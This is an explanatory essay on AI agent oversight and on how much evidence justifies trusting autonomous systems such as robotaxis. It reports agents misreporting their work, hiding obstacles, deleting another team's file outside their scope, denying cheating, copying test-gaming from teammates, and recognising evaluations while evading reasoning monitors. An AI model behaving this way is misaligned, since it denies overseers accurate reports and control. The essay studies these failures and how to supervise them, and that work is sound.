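Candour is especially important in an agent because users often learn about its other failures only from its own report. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, but this helps only people who use the models with such instructions.

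In 17.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent gave a false or misleading account. Most of these accounts described actions the agent had never taken. In one case, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later discovered it had missed one. The 73 experienced users in the study thought the more serious kinds of failure were harder to notice.

An agent that oversteps its authority may also hide this from its user. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. Asking the agent directly may not help. The AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when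 asked. According to CyberScoop, fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. It also reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

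Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries as well as dishonest reporting. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store exceeded its scope by deleting a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. A low cheating rate is therefore good news about both scope and candour, but it doesn't guarantee candour about honest failures. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the comparison, but it is also one of the two models that OpenAI found more likely to leave out obstacles.

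### Approval fatigue

The usual safeguard is to have the agent ask before it acts. Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks so often that its user stops paying attention to what she approves. Suppose it makes 200 requests a day and she has time to examine 20 properly. If the harmful requests look like all the others, she will properly examine only about one in ten of the harmful ones and approve the rest. Her approval is then on record for actions she never considered, which could matter if a court has to decide who was responsible.

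Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes further. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Nobody can test everything an agent might do, so people have to supervise it while it works.
- Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them, so supervisors fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary.
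- People who leave work to a machine for long periods lose the skill and alertness that supervision requires.
- If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward agents for being easy to approve, which makes supervisors more careless still.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that developers should give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. The third step extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to office work.

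The second step has good support. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, most people missed a serious error in work they had supervised, and some who read the agent's output line by line still could not judge it. The third step has weaker support. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who let AI do their work, such as students writing essays, and a person who checks an agent's work carefully might keep her skills or even improve them. Prolonged delegation may be what erodes people's skills and, as a result, their oversight. The feedback loop in the last step is a plausible prediction, but nobody has measured it yet.

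Usage data are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that people delegated a task to the company's coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) tried to separate habit from trust. They showed 56 students an AI system's answers to questions about seven videos and asked after each video how they would use the system for a similar task. With each further video, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22%, even after allowing for changes in trust, which suggests that a habit formed within a quarter of an hour. But the students chose to check the AI's work 58.7% of the time and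 to delegate fully only 12.2% of the time. Even among those who gave the highest trust rating, 37 of 64 choices were to check. The students were only stating what they intended to do, though, and the novices in the data-science task were less involved than they had intended to be.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate the documents a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Mittal and colleagues found some support for the objection, since users who had experienced a kind of failure thought it was easier to notice than other users did. Those users may have learned to spot it, or people may only know about the failures they noticed.

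Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired supervisor also has to read the explanations.

One reply to the objection that better-behaved agents will make supervision unnecessary is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on careless approvals would make matters worse. This reply gives the objection too little weight, because Gray Swan's figures suggest that the choice of agent can matter more than the supervisor. If a reviewer caught 90% of the cheating by an agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs, about 6.3% of runs would still contain cheating she had missed. That is nearly eight times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra with no reviewer. Supervision is still necessary for the remaining failures, but a person who sees one bad run in 125 will find it hard to stay alert.

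### When agents copy each other

Many agents now work in teams and build on one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which correct code failed. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

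Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. A single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests raised cheating from 4 agents in 68 to 30 in 68, even with no example to copy.

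Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted, but they could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code always failed.

Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after agents first saw the cheat's work, 30% were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. In a smaller team experiment, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted into the record: 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

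Vaid compares this with research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. In human groups, the norms of a professional role can counter that tendency. An accountant who joins a firm where everyone pads expenses has learned from her profession how accountants should behave, and she could lose her licence even if her colleagues approve of what she does. Such norms often fail, but they come from outside the group, so one bad example inside it doesn't change them. The agents had a written rule but no comparable role. They were also copies of the same model, so an example that persuaded one was likely to persuade nearly all of them, whereas a human team usually includes a few stubborn people.

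Training may be able to supply the equivalent of a role norm. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see an accepted cheat. This result may not carry over to other settings or versions, since Vaid cites research by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Agents also lose bad habits more easily than people, because starting a fresh agent removes most of the effect, and a manager has no equivalent way to reset an office's culture. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

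Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread by example, but they don't show how often a first cheat arises in ordinary work.

### Remedies

Of the 20 students who used OpenClaw, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger requests for confirmation. A preview of an email would have solved their main complaint, because a student can tell whether an email is what she wants to send. Previews would have helped little with the data-science task, where people could not see what was wrong even with the finished work in front of them. Long tasks are also difficult to preview, because an agent's later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones.

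If every step needs a preview, approval fatigue returns. It makes more sense to require approval based on how serious an action's consequences are. Pochampally and colleagues suggest settings like those on a phone, under which an agent would always ask before sending an email and never before searching files. People seem to want this kind of control. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday tasks for agents, and many were happy for the agent to do most of the work if a person kept the final say.

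Suppose the agent that made 200 requests a day now asks only about the 20 most consequential actions, and these include 90% of the harmful ones. The user has time to examine all 20, so she now examines 90% of the harmful actions instead of 10%. The agent carries out the other 10% without asking, so choosing which actions it must ask about is a safety decision. For example, someone has to decide that deleting a file from a shared store is consequential even when the agent's task is to free up space. Users who face too many settings may allow everything.

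Making actions reversible reduces the need to predict which ones are harmful. An agent could hold each email for an hour, move files to a recycling bin or work on a copy of a database. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work and then showing all the changes together, which suits reversible work well. But someone has to check the changes while they can still be reversed, and a reviewer won't know to restore a file if the agent conceals that it deleted it. The software should therefore keep its own log of what the agent did, which a reviewer can compare with the agent's account. Some actions, such as disclosing a customer's name, can't be reversed.

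Rotating reviewers, with enforced breaks, reduces fatigue without relying on a tired person to notice that she is tired. But a new reviewer, like Bainbridge's plant operators, has to take over without knowing what has been happening or why, so rotation probably works best between complete units of work. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors for reviewers to find. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 probably misses a fair number of real ones. Her employer can then give her a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and managers could easily use the scores to punish people.

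In teams of agents, what happens to rejected work matters more than the reviewer's verdict. Vaid's results suggest removing a cheating solution from the shared record, because labeling it "rejected" left it where other agents could copy it. The results also suggest fixing the faulty test, which had made cheating the only way to pass.

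## How much evidence justifies trusting an autonomous system

A practical driving test in Britain takes about 40 minutes. A learner who passes may then drive alone at night, in snow and on motorways for decades, although the examiner probably saw her do none of these things. If a new driverless car completed the same route without a fault, no sensible official would give it the same permission, even if the two drives were identical.

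### What a driving test takes for granted

A driving examiner knows a lot about a learner before the test because he knows about people. He can assume that she recognises a child in a Halloween costume, expects someone to run after a ball that rolls into the road, and doesn't want to kill anyone or die herself. The test only has to cover abilities that people don't all have, such as controlling a car and obeying road signs.

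Engineers often make the same assumptions. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, point out that the scales space agencies have used to judge whether a technology is ready are based on the assumption that a human controller will bring values and an understanding of context. They argue that this "implicit trustworthiness" doesn't transfer directly to an autonomous system.

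The examiner also knows roughly how earlier learners turned out. Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, puts the American road death rate in 2013 at 1.09 per 100 million miles, and nearly all of the drivers on those roads had passed a similar test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the general argument that a new item will probably perform like the rest of its population, provided that it belongs to that population. A learner clearly belongs with the earlier learners, but it is much less clear which population a new driverless car belongs to, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

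The examiner's assumptions can be wrong for some drivers. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Most of these drivers could presumably see well and wanted to live, but they were sober, alert and careful when the examiner tested them. A test measures what someone can do, which may differ from what they do later. This is partly why societies also need police, insurers and courts. Many American states bar newly licensed teenagers from driving late at night or with several young passengers.

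The driving test is still rational despite these failures, because the death rate of 1.09 already includes drunk and distracted drivers. People's failures are also mostly independent of one another and familiar to other road users, who know to keep away from a weaving car. A software fault can be in every car at once and may produce behaviour that no other road user expects. But when cars run the same software, every mile that one of them drives is also evidence about the rest, so a company could try to replace the examiner's assumptions with a very long test.

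### How many miles without a failure

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95% confidence, a tester needs a distance at which a car with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p

If a car's failure rate is p per mile or higher, it has at most a 5% chance of driving 3/p miles without failing. By this rule, a faultless 15-mile driving test shows only that a car fails less than once every five miles.

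Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to deaths. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. If one person died, the company could continue the test, but it would need about 435 million miles in total.

Good cars can easily fail this test. A car as safe as the average driver would be involved in about three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. It would need to be more than four times as safe as people to have an even chance. Comparing death rates could still show that a car is 20% safer than people, but Kalra and Paddock calculate that the car would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of success. If it were only 5% safer, it would need 215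 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can have good evidence about injuries long before it has much about deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does no worse.

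### A billion hours

Aircraft software has to meet a tougher standard, often fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/p rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

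Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics. If someone begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for at least another 1,000 hours without one, and a 95% chance of running for at least another 53. Even a long record of reliability can end suddenly. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

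Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less, because testers tend to find the most frequently triggered faults first. In data Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

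Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that simulation can greatly speed up testing, but add that people then have to trust the simulator and whatever marks the results as right or wrong. If the pedestrians in a driving simulator never behave unexpectedly, a billion simulated miles will reveal little about how a car responds to pedestrians who do.

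Some software may well be reliable enough for aircraft, but nobody can learn this from tests unless they start with strong grounds for confidence. The driving examiner gets such grounds from his knowledge of people, but makers of autonomous systems have to find them somewhere else.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. By its own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a result Fortune also reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three where Waymo would have expected 58 from human drivers.

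Differences this large are not due to chance, but the comparison could still be unfair. People do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure to account for them. Without this correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, which probably makes its cars look worse than they are.

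An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that insurers fund, reached a similar result. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes were serious enough to count. They could calculate these rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage and no law requires them to.

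This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars have been driving. There is much less evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused only about three over the same distance. A car that avoids most serious crashes very probably avoids many fatal ones too, but that is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones.

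In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars continued to operate on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

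The closure doesn't contradict the 82%, because Waymo's human figures exclude freeways. Waymo says nobody crashed or was hurt, so the incident would not appear in its crash statistics. Driving tests don't check for this kind of mistake either, because examiners take it for granted that a learner wouldn't drive around a police car into a closed road.

### Updates and new roads

Waymo keeps changing the software that its record describes, so the record has the same weakness as the score of a translation agent whose operator has replaced its model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one may be. On the strictest view, every update sets n back to zero. Hobbs and colleagues report a similar NASA rule, under which engineers need to qualify a design for flight only once, as long as it doesn't change.

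The strict view discards too much evidence, since most of the software usually stays the same. How quickly a company can notice a bad update depends on how common the harm is. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, Waymo can expect about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 23, and the company would probably notice within a month or two. But crashes with serious injuries happen only about once every five months, so Waymo could take several years to notice that their rate had doubled.

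New roads are harder to allow for. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from results in another. Quartz notes that the cars in Waymo's data drove only on urban roads that the company had already mapped. Some skills, such as recognising a cyclist, surely carry over to a new city. But freeways have higher speeds and different kinds of closures, which the cars would not encounter even in a billion miles on city streets.

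A company that wants to use old evidence on a new road should therefore state which conditions it thinks are the same as before, and test the rest separately. It could, for example, show that its cars detect pedestrians equally well in both places, then put a person at the wheel while it tests how the cars handle local roadworks. This needs far fewer miles than starting again, but it can miss a difference that nobody thought of.

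### Proofs, monitors and assurance cases

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design always has some property. Unlike testing, which covers only a sample of situations, a proof covers every situation its model describes. The Conversation gives the example of a guarantee that a car will never accelerate when it knows another car is directly ahead. This guarantee applies only if the car detects the other vehicle, so if its cameras miss a white van in bright sunlight, it can hit the van without violating the guarantee.

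Littlewood and Strigini identify two weaknesses in proofs. The first is that a proof may contain a mistake, in which case it is no evidence of how often the system will fail. Better tools can greatly reduce this problem. The second is that a proof is always about a description of the system and its surroundings, and no tool can guarantee that the description matches the world. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Engineers can do this for a car's brake controller, but it is much harder for software trained to recognise cyclists from images, because nobody can write an exact definition of how a cyclist looks to a camera.

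A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simpler program that checks the main system's behavior and overrides it when it breaks a rule. The collision avoidance system on the F-16 does this for a human pilot. A monitor in a driverless taxi could apply the brakes whenever the gap ahead became shorter than the car's stopping distance. Engineers don't have to understand everything the main software might do, as long as the monitor catches the dangerous results.

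The two failure rates can be multiplied only if the main software and the monitor fail independently. In that case, if the main software mishandles one dangerous situation in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 100, both would fail in one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the combined programs were much less reliable than independence would imply. Some situations are hard enough that both programs tend to fail in them. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the main software may also hide her from the monitor. The alarm on the Royal Majesty failed in a similar way, because both of the positions it compared came from the same instruments.

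Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a better calculation for monitors simple enough to be perfect, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Engineers estimate the chance that the monitor contains any fault at all, and then

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the main system fails × chance that the monitor is imperfect

If engineers are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, the chance that it and the main software both fail in a dangerous situation is at most one in a million. The calculation doesn't assume that the two fail independently, because it allows for an imperfect monitor that fails every time the main software does. The engineers need good reasons for their 99% confidence, which a proof could provide. Those reasons must cover the monitor's sensors as well as its program, and the monitor must have a safe action available.

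An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence to support a claim, such as that a taxi is safe enough for certain streets in daylight. It also sets out the assumptions and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The US National Academies want developers to separate a system's crucial properties from the merely desirable ones, and to make their assumptions about its environment more prominent. A good case for Waymo's freeway service would have had to explain how its cars recognise a closed road, so a reviewer could have asked what happens if the closure isn't on the map.

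Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and crash statistics as a check afterwards. This is the right order, since the statistics don't exist until the cars are on the road. But Waymo writes the safety case itself and also wants to sell rides, so the case needs a critical reader with enough access to check the evidence.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, and that any calculation of risk should include the remaining doubt. For example, an expert may be 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If she can't say how often it fails when she is wrong, the overall chance of failure could be as high as one in 100. Her 1% doubt then adds about a thousand times more to that chance than the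 failure rate she was asked to support.

Following good engineering practice doesn't remove doubt about a system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people who used a major international safety standard still could not agree on what following it showed about reliability. They also found that nobody was recording how often a property that had supposedly been proved turned out to be false.

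### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. But a learner driver may drive more carefully beside an examiner than alone, and Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution until the test ended. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

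OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the test report it published with the model in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Testers can no longer assume that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test, although recognising one doesn't prove that it does.

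Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, and behaves in the rest as it would in real work. Testers would then see only a tenth of its real failure rate. If they run 300 tests without a failure, the 3/p rule suggests a failure rate below 1%, but the real rate could be as high as 10%. If the agent recognises every test, more tests of the same kind will not help. Test recognition is also a reason for caution about GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, though that rate may be accurate.

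Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by building tests from records of real work, and they can check samples of the agent's work for actual users. If the agent fails much more often in that work than in tests, they know that the tests were misleading. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may catch many problems, but the Littlewood and Rushby calculation doesn't justify relying on them, because nobody could claim that such a monitor is probably perfect. A monitor that blocks access to certain files is simple enough to have a better chance of being perfect, and it works the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.

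### Permission in stages

If nobody can gather enough evidence before a system goes into use, officials could refuse permission indefinitely, grant it without that evidence or grant it gradually. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that officials plan from the start to revise as they learn more.

In Utah, a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

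By the 3/p rule, if the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the error rate is probably below 3%, and after 500 it is probably below 0.6%. These are weak guarantees by the standards of aviation. With an error rate just under 3%, the system could make about 12 serious errors in the next 400 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes would probably cause irritation that stops when the patient stops using the cream, but not for blood thinners, where a wrong dose can kill. A regulator can therefore decide how large the next stage should be by multiplying the number of people in it by the highest error rate the evidence still allows, and judging whether that many errors would be tolerable.

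The figures also depend on the physicians noticing the errors. If they catch only half, the limit after 500 patients is 1.2% instead of 0.6%. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next one closely. The weekly sample works best against common faults. If a new fault affected 2% of prescriptions and physicians checked 50 a week, they would have a 95% chance of checking at least one bad prescription within three weeks. They would probably take years to find an error that affected one patient in 10,000.

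The strongest argument for deploying autonomous systems in stages is that waiting can also do harm. About 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and a rule that kept every driverless car off the road until it was proved safe would also prevent anyone from gathering the proof. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, note that accepting smaller risks in the short term may lead to larger gains later. Littlewood and Strigini also allow for looser requirements early in a system's life, but they would treat this openly as a political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to overstate the technical evidence.

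The main objection is that some of the people who bear the early risks never agreed to them. Pedestrians can't choose which cars pass them, whereas a patient in Utah can see a doctor instead. Companies also have strong reasons to press for the next stage, and officials may find it hard to withdraw a service that people depend on. California's decision about freeways shows that officials can at least withdraw part of a service, which was easier in that case because freeways and city streets had separate permissions.

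The stage of supervision should also depend on the version of the system. If Nolla Health replaced its model after the 500th patient, reviewing a weekly sample would be too little supervision for the new model, even though the company had completed every stage. The physicians could go back to approving each prescription until the new model had treated 100 patients. That would delay some acne treatments by a few hours or days, but the short delay is worth accepting to find out whether the earlier results still apply.
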